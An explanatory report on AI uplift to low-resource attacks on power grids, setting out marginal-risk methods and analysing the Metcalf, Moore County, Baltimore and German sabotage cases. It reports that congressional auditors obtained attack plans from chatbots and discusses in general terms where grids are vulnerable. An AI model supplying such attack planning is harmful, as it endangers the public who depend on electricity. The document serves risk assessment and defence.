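# How much AI assistance lowers the bar for low-resource attacks on critical infrastructure

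## The question, and how added risk is measured

Critical infrastructure means systems, such as electricity and water supply, whose failure would seriously harm public safety or the economy. States can attack these systems, and so can low-resource attackers, meaning individuals or small groups with little money, little training and no state backing. These attackers can now ask chatbots for help and buy drones that fly part of a route without a pilot. Researchers, governments and AI companies disagree about how much either technology adds to the danger.

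Both sides accept that low-resource attackers have cut power without AI. Sceptics conclude that knowledge was never the obstacle, so a machine that supplies it changes little. Those who are more worried ask how many more people would try if preparation took an evening. Test results alone do not resolve this disagreement. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, when congressional auditors obtained attack plans from four chatbots in spring 2026, the information was not new, but the chatbots put it together within hours instead of weeks or months. Whether that is alarming depends on what an attacker could have done without the chatbots and on whether faster planning leads to blackouts.

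### What a substation does, and why one loss rarely causes a blackout

Electricity leaves a power station at a fairly low voltage. Transformers raise the voltage for transmission, because a line that carries the same power at double the voltage needs half the current and loses a quarter as much energy as heat. Near a town, other transformers lower the voltage in steps. Much of this happens at substations, where electricity changes voltage or operators switch it between lines. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Reliability Primer* (2024) explains that substations also house protective equipment, which detects faults and disconnects as little of the network as possible.

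Electricity is still expensive to store in large amounts, so generation on a power grid has to match demand from moment to moment. Current also flows along every available path, so when one line disconnects, its load shifts immediately to the remaining lines. If those overload and disconnect in turn, the failure spreads in what engineers call a cascade.

Operators therefore run the grid under the N-1 criterion, which requires that it always be able to lose its single most important generator or transmission facility without pushing the rest past emergency limits. Suppose three identical lines, each able to carry 100 units of power, serve a city that needs 180. Each line carries 60, and if one fails, the other two can carry 90 each. If the city needed 240, each line would carry 80, and losing one would require the other two to carry 120 each, more than they can handle. After a loss, operators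 have at most 30 minutes to adjust the system so that it could withstand the next-worst one. According to FERC, most areas can withstand losing two or more facilities at once.

The rule was made for lightning, falling trees and worn-out equipment, but it also helps against sabotage. An attacker may destroy an expensive component without cutting anyone's power. The rule protects the wider system from a cascade but does not guarantee supply to each street, so a local outage is still possible. This report measures risk by the service that people lose, so a damaged fence or a burnt cable that interrupts nothing does not count, though it is a crime and costs the utility money.

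### Uplift, baseline and marginal risk

Uplift here means how much more a person can do with AI than without it, though the field has no settled definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists competing usages: the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute limits uplift studies to harmful tasks and bad actors, and OpenAI has used the term for the gain of one model version over another. Under OpenAI's usage, a model could show large uplift and still provide nothing that a person couldn't find in a library with enough time.

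The baseline is what an attacker could achieve with search engines, books and other people, but no AI. Marginal risk is the expected harm with AI available, minus the expected harm at that baseline. It is measured across a society, so it doesn't always rise with uplift, which is measured for one person. For example, a student whose attack plans improve greatly with AI but who never attacks anything adds no marginal risk.

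The idea became established in AI policy largely through *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The paper is about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they are used. It criticises a common kind of argument, in which a model is called dangerous because it gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, even though the same information was already on the internet. It proposes six steps based on threat modelling in computer security. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, and only then looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk. The last two steps are to assess how easily defenders could adapt and to state the analyst's assumptions.

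Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six were not necessarily wrong, but none was enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps themselves, they found that open models added considerable risk in the making of sexual images of real people without consent, but little in the automated search for software flaws. The second finding is now dated, as it was made when they knew of no malicious user who had automated that search with an open model. Two years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, described an AI agent that found 77% of the flaws in real software in one competition, and criminal groups that use general-purpose AI in their operations. The framework allows for such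 developments because it includes reassessing the risk as models and defences change.

The measured risk then depends heavily on the choice of baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists several in use: human performance on a task, the world at some earlier date, or the company's own previous model. GovAI also found that some companies' policies let them weaken their precautions if a competitor has already released a similar model with weaker ones. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* groups baselines into two types, those without modern AI and those that include the riskiest models already on the market, and notes that developers are inconsistent about which they mean.

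A moving baseline, which compares each model with the one before it, can hide a large total increase in risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, repeat the comparison with a frog in slowly heating water. If ten successive models each raised a risk by a hypothetical 5% over the previous one, every release would look harmless, but the total risk would grow by 63%. Measuring what AI as a whole has added therefore requires a fixed baseline without AI.

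That baseline is getting harder to observe, however, because search engines now build AI into their results and AI writes some of the pages they find. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, warns that a comparison group with "only" the internet may therefore receive some AI help. If that help improves the group's performance, the measured uplift will be too small.

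### Putting the pieces into a formula

Other high-risk industries have long calculated risk as a product, and Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt the practice to AI. They multiply how often someone sets off a chain of events, the probability that the whole chain runs to its end, and the harm that results. For attacks on a grid or a water utility this becomes:

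**expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt disrupts service × average harm per disruption**

The number of attempts depends on how many attackers there are and how often each one tries. To succeed, an attacker has to plan the attack, prepare without being caught, and then carry it out. The chance that an attempt succeeds is the product of the chances of completing each stage, given that the earlier stages succeeded.

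In this example, whose figures are all invented, attackers make ten attempts a year. Planning succeeds 8 times in 10, preparation then goes unnoticed 5 times in 10, and the attack itself then works 1 time in 4. Each attempt therefore has a 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 1 in 10, chance of success, which gives one disruption a year on average. Each disruption causes 100,000 customer-hours of lost power, where a customer-hour is one metered account, often a household, without power for one hour.

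| Invented case | Attempts | Planning | Preparing unnoticed | Carrying out | Expected customer-hours lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 100,000 |
| Perfect planning help | 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 125,000 |
| Twice the attempts | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 200,000 |
| Perfect planning and twice the attempts | 20 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 250,000 |
| Perfect planning, but more exposure | 10 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 100,000 |

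If planning already succeeds 8 times in 10, perfect help with planning raises the total by a quarter. No better chatbot could raise it further through planning alone, because a probability cannot exceed 1. In general, help with a stage that already succeeds with probability *p* can multiply the risk by at most 1/*p*. If planning succeeded only 1 time in 10, perfect help could multiply the risk by ten. The sceptic's case therefore depends on the factual claim that planning was already the easy part. There is no such limit on the number of attempts, and if AI doubles that number while nothing else changes, it doubles the harm.

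Both results depend on simplifications. A better plan may also raise the odds of success at later stages or increase the final damage, which would make the gain larger than a quarter. The people AI draws in may be less capable than those who would have tried anyway. If ten newcomers succeed half as often as the first ten attackers, doubling the attempts raises the expected number of successful attacks by 50% rather than 100%.

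AI can also lower a factor. The last row of the table shows that if the attacker's conversations with a chatbot lower the chance of preparing unnoticed from 5 in 10 to 4 in 10, the whole benefit of a perfect plan is lost. A company that monitors its service can see a request and suspend the account, whereas someone who reads a library book doesn't reveal their intentions to anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models still make things up and give misleading advice. Such errors may spoil a plan. Defenders also use the same tools. It is doubtful how much of this applies to open-weight models, since by default their developers don't see what users do with them.

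Real estimates of these factors are rough. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried the method on nine kinds of cyberattack. They set the baseline without AI from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. Nine human experts then estimated, for one kind of attack, what the factors would be if attackers had AI that reached given scores on standard hacking tests. The team also had language models play the part of experts for all nine kinds. A computer then drew thousands of combinations from the estimates to produce a range of outcomes that reflected the uncertainty in each factor. In seven of the nine risk models, AI at its 2025 level raised the risk. The team distinguished "efficacy uplift", a better chance of success, from "volume uplift", a larger number of attacks, and found that no single factor accounted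 for the increase across the nine models.

These are judgements, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The human experts differed far more over quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than over probabilities. This matters a good deal for power and water, because it means the factor with no ceiling is among those experts agree on least.

### Three kinds of evidence

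Past attacks are the best guide to the baseline. They show what people managed without AI, how often they tried and how much service their victims lost. They are less useful for measuring what AI adds, because serious attacks are rare and investigators may never learn what an attacker read or asked a chatbot. A rise in attacks after 2022, when chatbots became popular, could have many causes. Even a chat log on a suspect's phone would show only that he consulted a model, not whether he would have failed without it.

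Tests of what a model can produce are faster and easier to repeat. A researcher sends requests, and experts judge whether the answers would work. These tests can show that safeguards (the refusals, filters, monitoring and account suspensions that AI companies use to try to prevent misuse) have failed. But they mostly cover the planning stage, and are weak evidence of whether a novice would ask the right questions, notice the errors, or get through the other two stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk, and often seems to overstate practical usefulness.

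Trials that compare people with and without AI are the only one of the three that measures uplift directly. Researchers assign participants at random, so that a difference between the groups comes from the AI and not from the kind of person who chooses to use it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish three scores: for people alone, for the AI alone and for people with the AI. In an invented example, people score 40, the model scores 70 and people using the model score 45. The uplift is 5 points, but without the third score a reader might estimate it as 30, the gap between the model and people alone. Because a trial recruits its participants and assigns them the task, it can't measure how many people, given the same help, would decide to attack anything.

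## Attacks on American substations without AI

Two attacks dominate the American debate about grid security: the April 2013 attack on the Metcalf substation in California and the December 2022 attack in Moore County, North Carolina. Metcalf came almost ten years before chatbots were in common use. Moore County came three days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI is very unlikely to have played a part. Both attacks therefore show what was possible without AI. Police have arrested nobody for either attack, so the common belief that the attackers were low-resource is an assumption.

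### Metcalf, 2013

At 1:37 a.m. on 16 April 2013, security staff at Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) received an intrusion alarm from the company's Metcalf substation, near San Jose. The state utility regulator's incident report (CPUC, 2014) recorded more than $15 million in property damage. Repairs took 27 days, according to Mic's *There Was a Potential Terrorist Attack in California in 2013*.

The attack cut power to few people and caused no large blackout. Some nearby neighbourhoods went dark for a time, but the number of customers affected is not well documented. Demand was very low at that hour, and grid operators could draw electricity from other sources, including power stations in Silicon Valley. Even so, they had to scramble to keep the lights on, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on electric grid raises alarm* (2014).

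The attackers' identity and motive are still unknown. PG&E at first described the attack as vandalism. Ten months later Jon Wellinghoff, who chaired the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) when it happened, called it terrorism and said it could have been disastrous in slightly different circumstances. A retired PG&E vice-president thought it was a dress rehearsal. An FBI spokesman did not link it to any terrorist organisation, and a decade later no one had been arrested, according to the military news site SOFREP. The *Los Angeles Times* said the attackers had some knowledge of electrical utilities, which is equally consistent with a disgruntled worker or a careful outsider.

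In the terms of the risk formula, the Metcalf attackers succeeded at planning, preparation and the attack itself. The grid's spare capacity limited the harm by keeping the last factor, the service lost per attack, low. A chatbot could not have removed that capacity, but it might in principle have helped someone account for it better when planning, so Metcalf does not show that planning help is worthless. The attackers did $15 million of damage and avoided arrest without AI, but the damage was not enough to cause a blackout.

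### Moore County, 2022

At about seven in the evening on Saturday, 3 December 2022, an attack on two substations owned by the local utility, Duke Energy, cut power to nearly every electricity customer in Moore County, North Carolina. According to Practical Engineering's *What Really Happened with the Substation Attack in North Carolina?*, about 45,000 customers lost power, and the last of them got it back four days later, on Wednesday evening. Schools closed during the outage. Local accounts, such as the Sandhills Sentinel's *Sheriff says investigation of 2022 substation attack remains active* (2023), say the outage lasted five days, probably because they count both Saturday and Wednesday.

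If all 45,000 customers had been without power for the full 96 hours, the outage would have totaled about 4.3 million customer-hours. The true figure is lower because some customers got power back before Wednesday. Customer-hours also don't measure the worst consequence, the death of Karin Zoanelli. She had chronic lung disease and died when the blackout shut off her breathing device, according to WSOC-TV's *Moore County family seeks justice four years after fatal substation attack* (2026).

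After the Metcalf attack, operators had other ways to supply customers around San Jose while PG&E made repairs. Moore County had too little local redundancy for that, so customers had to wait until Duke Energy repaired the damage. The failure stayed within the county, as the N-1 criterion is meant to ensure, but the criterion did not help customers there.

| | Metcalf | Moore County |
|---|---|---|
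| Date | 16 April 2013 | 3 December 2022 |
| Customers who lost power | Some nearby neighbourhoods; no reliable count | About 45,000 |
| Length of outage | Brief | Up to four days |
| Cost of the damage | More than $15 million | No established public figure |
| Arrests | None in the decade that followed | None by December 2026 |

A year after the attack, the county sheriff, Ronnie Fields, said that detectives had pursued hundreds of leads. George (2025) reported in *Moore County substation shooting attack still unsolved 3 years later* that there were no new leads by the third anniversary. In December 2026, WSOC-TV found that federal and local investigators had still arrested nobody.

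Officials suspected early on that the attackers had expert help or experience. Fields said they "knew exactly what they were doing", and the FBI asked Duke Energy for records of employees it had recently dismissed. Brian Harrell, a former assistant secretary for infrastructure protection at the Department of Homeland Security, told ASIS International, an association of security professionals, that he was certain they had inside knowledge. It is hard to be that certain without a suspect, but the answer affects how much AI could help future attackers. If blacking out the county took an insider, outsiders would have found the attack hard to plan, and a tool that gave them something like an insider's understanding could make many more people capable of one. AI would make less difference if an ordinary resident did it.

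An attack in Washington state later the same month suggests that expertise was not essential to causing outages, although the attackers did not get away with it. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported damage to several substations and more than 14,000 outages across two utilities. Investigators soon had suspects, whom Harrell described as "careless and sloppy" compared with whoever attacked Moore County.

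Other attackers have also ended up in court. A man who attacked a substation in 2016 pleaded guilty in 2019 and received eight years in prison. *Power Grid Attacker Pleads Guilty, Faces Up to 20 Years* (McClallen, 2026) reports that another man admitted to substation attacks in December 2026, in a case that spanned Oregon and Washington. The Moore County attackers are still free and could attack again. An arrest doesn't help customers who have already lost power, but it stops that attacker from trying again and may deter others, which lowers the number of attempts in the formula.

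### The Baltimore plot

Most public knowledge of how grid attackers prepare comes from failed plots. The most detailed example is a plan by two white supremacists to attack several substations around Baltimore, which ended when federal authorities charged them both in early 2023.

Brandon Russell, the founder of a small neo-Nazi group, lived in Florida, and Sarah Beth Clendaniel lived in Maryland. They became acquainted in 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Woman Pleads Guilty to Conspiring*. Russell recruited her to a plan to attack the power grid, as Bloomberg Law's *Man Sentenced to 20 Years for Racist Plot Targeting Power Grid* (2025) reports, and the two hoped to cause a "cascading failure" with losses above $75 million. Their aim was political, and prosecutors said Clendaniel wanted to destabilise the government.

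She also described her intentions over the phone to a confidential informant, and transcripts of the recorded calls became evidence in the case, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Woman sentenced to 18 years in Neo-Nazi plot*. She was still trying to get what she needed for the attack at the time.

Clendaniel pleaded guilty in May 2024. That September, a judge sentenced her to 18 years in prison, a concurrent 15 years for a firearms offence, and lifetime supervision, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Woman Sentenced for Conspiring to Destroy the Baltimore Region Power Grid*. Russell was convicted at trial. Reuters' *Neo-Nazi leader sentenced to 20 years for plot* (2025) reports that he received 20 years, the maximum for the offence, and lifetime supervision.

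At his sentencing, Russell's lawyers argued that he was less to blame than Clendaniel because she was the one prepared to carry out the attack. Judge James Bredar disagreed. He said Russell was "the brains of the operation" and was willing to work through others, The Baltimore Banner reported.

That division of labour was also the plot's weak point. Russell had a goal and a plan but was in another state, so he needed somebody in Maryland. He found Clendaniel, and *Woman sentenced to 18 years for plotting with neo-Nazi leader* (Skene, 2024) describes her as struggling with addiction and past trauma. Each additional conspirator may confide in the wrong person, and Clendaniel did. In the formula's terms, the attempt failed at the stage of preparing unnoticed. Informants and undercover agents also ended the 2024 plot to attack a Nashville substation by drone.

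The $75 million and the cascade were what the conspirators intended, which is weak evidence that they could have achieved either. They may well have misjudged the grid, in which case the plan would have failed even without the informant. A chatbot might have corrected some of their errors, but it could not have travelled to Maryland for Russell or made Clendaniel more discreet.

AI could, however, help a plotter stay hidden. People who want advice on an attack have generally had to ask other people, some of whom turn out to be informants. Asking a chatbot instead avoids one such conversation, but the company that runs it may notice the request unless the plotter uses an open-weight model. A chatbot would not have saved the Baltimore plot, because Russell was looking for someone to act rather than for advice. It could matter more for a person who intends to act alone.

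The Baltimore case also does not show that most plots fail because somebody talks, since court files over-represent plotters who do. Plots that involve an informant are the ones that reach court, where the details come out. The people who attacked Metcalf and Moore County either told nobody or told only people who kept quiet, so there is no record of how they prepared.

### How many incidents there are, and how few cut power

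Two sets of figures cover physical incidents on the grid, and they differ by a factor of ten or more. American utilities must report emergencies and disturbances to the Department of Energy, which publishes the reports in its *Electric Disturbance Events (OE-417) Annual Summaries*, with records back to 2000. Utilities in the United States and Canada also report incidents, including many smaller ones, to an industry clearinghouse, the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC).

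| Year | Physical incidents reported to the Department of Energy | Physical incidents shared with E-ISAC | Effect on supply, among those shared with E-ISAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 99 | — | About 35 outages |
| 2022 | 163 | 1,665 | 60 outages |
| 2023 | 185 | — | — |
| 2024 | 220 in the western grid alone | More than 4,500 | Under 3% affected operations |

The Department of Energy figures come from different tallies of its data, so small changes from year to year mean little. ASIS International reported the 99 for 2021 and at least 108 for the first eight months of 2022. The total for 2022 is the sum of four categories in Axios' *Attacks on power grid raise alarm among top officials* (2023). The 185 for 2023, a record at the time, comes from Morehouse's *Tensions at home and abroad pose growing threat to US grid* (2024). It covers "mostly" physical attacks or threats, so it may include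 a few incidents of other kinds.

Most of these incidents were nothing like the Moore County attack. Of the 163 in 2022, utilities listed 80 as vandalism, 57 as suspicious activity, which can include someone photographing a substation, 25 as physical attacks and one as sabotage. About one in six reports therefore concerned what most people would call an attack. The breakdown has no separate category for theft, which is among the main causes of trouble in other data.

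Few of the incidents cut anyone's power. Politico obtained the clearinghouse's report for 2022, in which 60 of the 1,665 incidents (3.6%) led to outages. NRECA's *2024 Threat Intelligence Year In Review*, written for the country's electricity cooperatives, reports more than 4,500 incidents in 2024. Fewer than 3% of them, or roughly 135 at most, affected the grid's operation, which does not necessarily mean that customers lost power. Vandalism, theft and tampering were among the main causes.

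Incident totals for the western grid can mislead. WECC, which oversees reliability there, shows 220 incidents in 2024 in its *State of the Interconnection 2025* (2025), up from 107 the year before. Most of the increase came from one organisation that had begun to report many more minor incidents. Very few of the 220 affected supply. E-ISAC sorts incidents into four levels of severity, and in 2024 the vast majority were in the level for crimes with no impact on the grid. Much less than 1% reached the highest level.

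Other cases are missing from the totals because police who investigate a suspected plot do not necessarily inform the Department of Energy. The department also does not track how many incidents lead to prosecution. Asked how many attacks on the grid take place, Wellinghoff told Politico, "We have no idea". Michael Mabee, a private researcher who has followed the subject for years, estimated in an interview with Marketplace (2023) that there had been about 1,000 since 2010. That is somewhat under 80 a year, in line with the government's count, but like that count it includes everything from vandalism to the Metcalf attack.

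Most of the 1,665 incidents were not attempts to cause a blackout, so the 3.6% is not the chance that an attack succeeds. Metal thieves, for example, usually don't intend to cut anyone's power, though they sometimes do so by accident. Estimating the formula's middle factor would require knowing how many people set out to cause an outage, and nobody publishes that number. Databases also omit people who considered an attack but gave up because they could not work out how to do it, and this group matters most for estimating the effect of AI. Because past attacks involve only people who could manage the planning, they can't be used to estimate how many others it held back.

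Attacks were becoming more frequent before chatbots could have contributed much. Incidents that led to outages rose by 71% between 2021 and 2022. Law enforcement officials attributed much of the growth in attacks to white nationalists and other far-right extremists, who they said were sharing tactical advice on online forums. Attackers in 2022 could therefore already get free advice from other extremists, and a chatbot provides uplift only if it improves on that advice. No one could reasonably attribute a further rise after 2022 to AI unless it exceeded the existing trend, and reporting habits changed so much in the West that a modest effect would not show up in the figures.

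### The security standard that followed Metcalf

The Metcalf attack changed policy far more than it disrupted supply. The Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* (2018) calls it a turning point, after which utilities across the country reorganised their security programmes. PG&E announced that it would spend $100 million over three years on its own substations. Congress and FERC also took up the matter, which led the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the body that writes grid reliability rules under FERC's supervision, to produce a mandatory standard, CIP-014. FERC approved it in November 2014, and it took effect the following January.

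FERC's *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014) is intended to protect the most critical facilities of the high-voltage grid. Owners of large transmission substations must identify which ones, if lost, could destabilise the wider grid or start cascading failures, and an independent party checks that assessment. For each substation identified, the owner must then evaluate the threats to it and write and carry out a security plan, which an outside reviewer examines. These security requirements don't apply to other substations, however many local customers they serve.

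Critics object that the standard applies in full to only a small fraction of the tens of thousands of substations in the United States. Mabee told Marketplace that it "has not been effective" and pointed out that attacks had continued. The complaint gained weight after the Moore County attack, which cut power to 45,000 customers for days without endangering the wider system. Later that month, FERC asked NERC to consider whether the standard should apply to more sites.

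NERC replied in spring 2023 that it should not, at least for now. Its report rejected a uniform minimum of physical protection for all substations and favoured concentrating the industry's limited resources on the sites whose loss would do the most damage. NERC acknowledged that further data could show that more types of substation needed assessment, and it agreed to hold a technical conference with FERC's staff on the question.

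The two sides are partly talking about different harms. Mabee worries about a long national blackout and what people would do in one, and a rule about the most critical sites is at least aimed at that danger. The Moore County attack caused a local outage, and a rule designed to prevent cascading failures could fully achieve that goal and still allow many more outages like it. Continued incidents are therefore weaker evidence against the standard than Mabee supposes, because most are minor and occur at sites it was never meant to cover. They are better evidence that the standard leaves local outages for others to address.

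Utilities decide for themselves how much to spend on protecting ordinary substations, within what their regulators let them charge customers. The Congressional Research Service argued that security would depend on lasting changes in how companies set priorities as well as on short-term compliance. Duke Energy has added monitoring since 2022. Besides installing fences and cameras, utilities can add local capacity and speed up repairs, which limits what an attack can achieve and also helps after storms. Because these measures hinder the attack itself or limit the harm that follows, they work equally well whether the attacker took advice from an extremist forum, a former colleague or a chatbot.

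## Sabotage of the German grid, 2025–2026

Between September 2025 and September 2026, saboteurs attacked the German power grid at least four times. Two arson attacks in Berlin each left tens of thousands of households without electricity, in one case for days in freezing weather. Two attacks on the high-voltage grid on 1 September 2026 shut down a total of six large generating units, but no consumer lost power.

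Chatbots were in wide use throughout this period, so unlike Metcalf and Moore County, these attacks are not evidence of what people can do without AI. Published reports of the four attacks do not mention AI among the attackers' means, and as far as is publicly known, investigators have not said whether anyone used it. The attacks are therefore not evidence for or against uplift from AI. They are more useful as evidence of how a grid copes with sabotage and how its attackers are found.

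| Attack | Customers who lost power | Who claimed it | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southeast Berlin, 9 September 2025 | About 50,000 households | "Some anarchists" | Investigators reportedly consider the letter genuine |
| Southwest Berlin, 3 January 2026 | 45,400 households and 2,200 commercial customers | Vulkangruppe, a far-left group | Federal terrorism investigation, unsolved in September 2026 |
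| Brandenburg, 1 September 2026 | None | Author of letters against fossil fuels | Suspect in custody |
| Near Cologne, 1 September 2026 | None | Same author | Same suspect |

### The Berlin arson attacks

The first fire, on 9 September 2025, caused a large outage across several districts in the southeast of the city, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Sabotageakte gegen kritische Infrastrukturen in Deutschland seit 2020* (2025), a government reply to questions from members of parliament. In a letter claiming responsibility, the writers said they were acting against companies in a technology park. They wrote that they had not intended to cut off residents of other districts but accepted it as collateral damage. By November investigators reportedly believed the letter was genuine, though they found the signature, "some anarchists", a little strange.

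If the writers were honest about their aims, much of the harm was a side effect. These attackers caused a larger outage than they say they wanted, whereas the Baltimore conspirators probably hoped for far more than they could have achieved. Better planning would therefore not always leave more customers without power, although attackers who find a larger outage acceptable are unlikely to put much effort into avoiding it.

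The second arson attack, on 3 January 2026, cut power in southwest Berlin and also disrupted district heating. stol.it's *Nach Brandanschlag weiter Tausende ohne Strom in Berlin* calls the outage the city's longest since the Second World War. Soldiers supplied diesel for emergency generators and handed out soup and tea, while museums, cinemas and the zoo took in people who needed to get warm.

The outage lasted about four days. On 6 January about 24,700 households and 1,120 businesses still had no electricity, according to DW's *German prosecutors open terror probe into Berlin blackout* (2026). Sexton, Inayatullah and Jones (2026), in *Germany news*, reported that everyone had power again on 7 January.

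The attack probably caused a loss of roughly 1.9 to 4.6 million customer-hours of service. The upper figure applies if all 47,600 customers were without power for 96 hours. The lower figure includes only customers still without power on 6 January, and only the three days up to then. This puts the attack in the same range as the one in Moore County, where the upper limit was 4.3 million. The number of people affected is less certain. DW later wrote of hundreds of thousands, but at two people per household, 45,400 households make about 90,000 people.

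The Vulkangruppe, or Volcano Group, claimed the January attack in a letter and said its target was the fossil fuel economy. Berlin's interior senator, Iris Spranger, called the letter authentic and described the attack as left-wing terrorism prepared in great secrecy. Federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation on 6 January, with sabotage and arson among the possible offences. Eight months later, DW's *How vulnerable is Germany's infrastructure?* (2026) still described the case as unsolved. Such a letter gives investigators a motive and perhaps a milieu to search, but it does not identify a suspect.

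### Two attacks in one day

On the morning of 1 September 2026, an attack near a coal-fired power station in Brandenburg, in eastern Germany, caused two short circuits, and one generating unit shut down temporarily. That evening, a short circuit near Cologne, in western Germany, put several power lines out of service. RWE, which owns the coal plants connected there, said that five units with a combined capacity of 4,200 megawatts had gone offline, according to ABC News' *German authorities probe suspected sabotage after 2 power substation disruptions* (2026). That is roughly what three or four large nuclear reactors can produce.

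Amprion, which operates the high-voltage grid in the area, confirmed that consumers did not lose power, according to The Insider's *Germany investigates second suspected electricity grid sabotage case* (2026). The grid lost somewhat less than 4.2 gigawatts of production because not all of the units were running when the attack happened. RWE expected to restore 2.6 gigawatts of capacity the next day and the remaining 1.6 gigawatts over the weekend. Herbert Saurugg, who heads the Austrian Society for Crisis Preparedness, told The Insider that recent sabotage had shown that even a 3-gigawatt loss was manageable.

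When several generating units stop at once, other plants can raise their output and Germany can draw power from the interconnected European network. That power can't reach a neighbourhood in Berlin if fire destroys its connection to the rest of the grid.

An attack's size in gigawatts is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does. The attack near Cologne stopped much of a region's coal generation, but no consumers lost power. The Berlin fires damaged a much smaller part of the system and left tens of thousands of homes without power. Metcalf and Moore County differed in much the same way. The September attacks still cost the plants' owners money and used reserves that the grid would have needed if something else had failed that evening.

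### The suspect

German officials did not at first suspect a lone attacker. The government had just blamed Russia for an attempted drone attack on Leipzig/Halle Airport in August, and Brandenburg's interior minister, Jan Redmann, said foreign powers might be behind the attack in his state. Herbert Reul, his counterpart in North Rhine-Westphalia, the state that includes Cologne, said on 2 September that investigators were considering both sabotage ordered by a foreign state and left-wing extremism.

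Two days later Alexander Dobrindt, the federal interior minister, said the authorities believed a single climate activist was responsible. German news organisations had received letters claiming responsibility for the attacks, and one letter declared that generating electricity from fossil fuels was a crime. According to Meduza's *German police detain substation sabotage suspect near a power plant* (2026), the letters included the presumed sender's full address, which led police to a 48-year-old man. Dobrindt said the letters also contained details that only the perpetrator could have known (Connor, *Germany*, 2026).

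Police arrested the man on 8 September near another power station in North Rhine-Westphalia. He offered no resistance, according to ABC News' *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search* (2026). Reul said the man had wanted to continue and that everything so far pointed to one person acting alone. onvista's *Stromnetz-Angriff* (2026) reports that a court remanded him in custody the next day on suspicion of disrupting public services and destroying important equipment, among other offences. Prosecutors in Saxony were already investigating attempted attacks there. Their appeal for information, Generalstaatsanwaltschaft Dresden's *Angriffe auf elektrische Infrastruktur in Sachsen* (2026), lists attempted anti-constitutional sabotage among the suspected offences.

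Federal prosecutors in Karlsruhe took over the cases on 10 September because of their seriousness, according to Abendzeitung's *Über 160 Sabotageziele?* (2026). In the latest reported step, an investigating judge at the Federal Court of Justice put an arrest warrant for the suspect into effect on 8 October, according to *Sabotage am Stromnetz* (2026). No court has yet considered whether he is guilty.

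If the prosecutors are right, the effects of an attack are weaker evidence of the attacker's resources or expertise than is commonly assumed. Senior officials initially thought a state might be behind the two attacks, which happened several hundred kilometres apart on the same day, one of them taking five generating units offline. Within the week they attributed both to one man. Officials in Moore County likewise concluded from the effects of an attack that the people behind it had expert help. They may be correct, but the German case is a reason for caution. It also suggests that a lone person, with no partner who might talk to an informant, can get further than the Baltimore plot implied.

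The suspect appears to have given up this advantage by putting his address on the letters. Many political attackers want the public to know why they acted, and any message they send gives police something to work with. How much it helps varies a great deal, however, since the two Berlin letters didn't include an address.

Investigators connect the man with about half a dozen places in three states. At least two of the attempts caused short circuits, and none cut off a consumer. Such attacks may still be able to cause an outage. If each of six independent attempts had a 3 in 10 chance of causing one, all six would fail about 12% of the time. Attempts by one person within one week are not independent, because the same error can spoil all of them, so the German series is weaker evidence of the odds than six separate cases would be.

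### How large an outage sabotage could cause

Martin Braun directs Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Energy Economics and Energy System Technology. In The Insider's *Coordinated attacks on energy infrastructure could cause major regional outages in Germany* (2026), he says physical attacks could plausibly cause a regional outage, which could last a long time. He considers a lasting nationwide blackout technically possible but far harder to cause, because several failures would have to coincide and the grid's protection, reserves and operators would all have to fail to contain them.

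Germany's transmission grid also follows the N-1 criterion, but Braun points out that damage to several components at once is a harder test than an ordinary technical fault, and he thinks resilience planning should account for it. He rejects a fixed threshold, in gigawatts or number of substations, beyond which the system would collapse, because the result depends too much on the state of the grid at that moment. For the same reason, the uneventful outcome of 1 September does not guarantee a similar one when demand is high and other equipment is out of service.

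How long an outage lasts doesn't depend only on how far it spreads. The outage from the January attack never spread beyond one part of Berlin, but it lasted four days. This supports Braun's emphasis on spare equipment, repair logistics, secure communications and regular practice in restoring supply. Finishing repairs in two days would have reduced the lost service by roughly half.

Christian Rehtanz, who heads an energy institute at the Technical University of Dortmund, is more dismissive of the danger of a large blackout. He told The Insider that the European grid has split into separate sections several times, and that each section kept running with only minor interruptions. He also argues that the more effort an attack requires, the more likely someone is to notice the preparations. He called the September attacks pinpricks, meant to show that attacks are possible.

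The point about effort matters for the formula because it links the harm an attacker aims for to the chance of being caught. If Rehtanz is right, a more harmful plan is also more likely to fail before it starts. Advice on what to do would not remove that risk, which comes from having to acquire things, travel and perhaps recruit. The argument is plausible, but it rests on his judgement rather than a count of plots, and the September suspect allegedly prepared attacks in three states before anybody stopped him.

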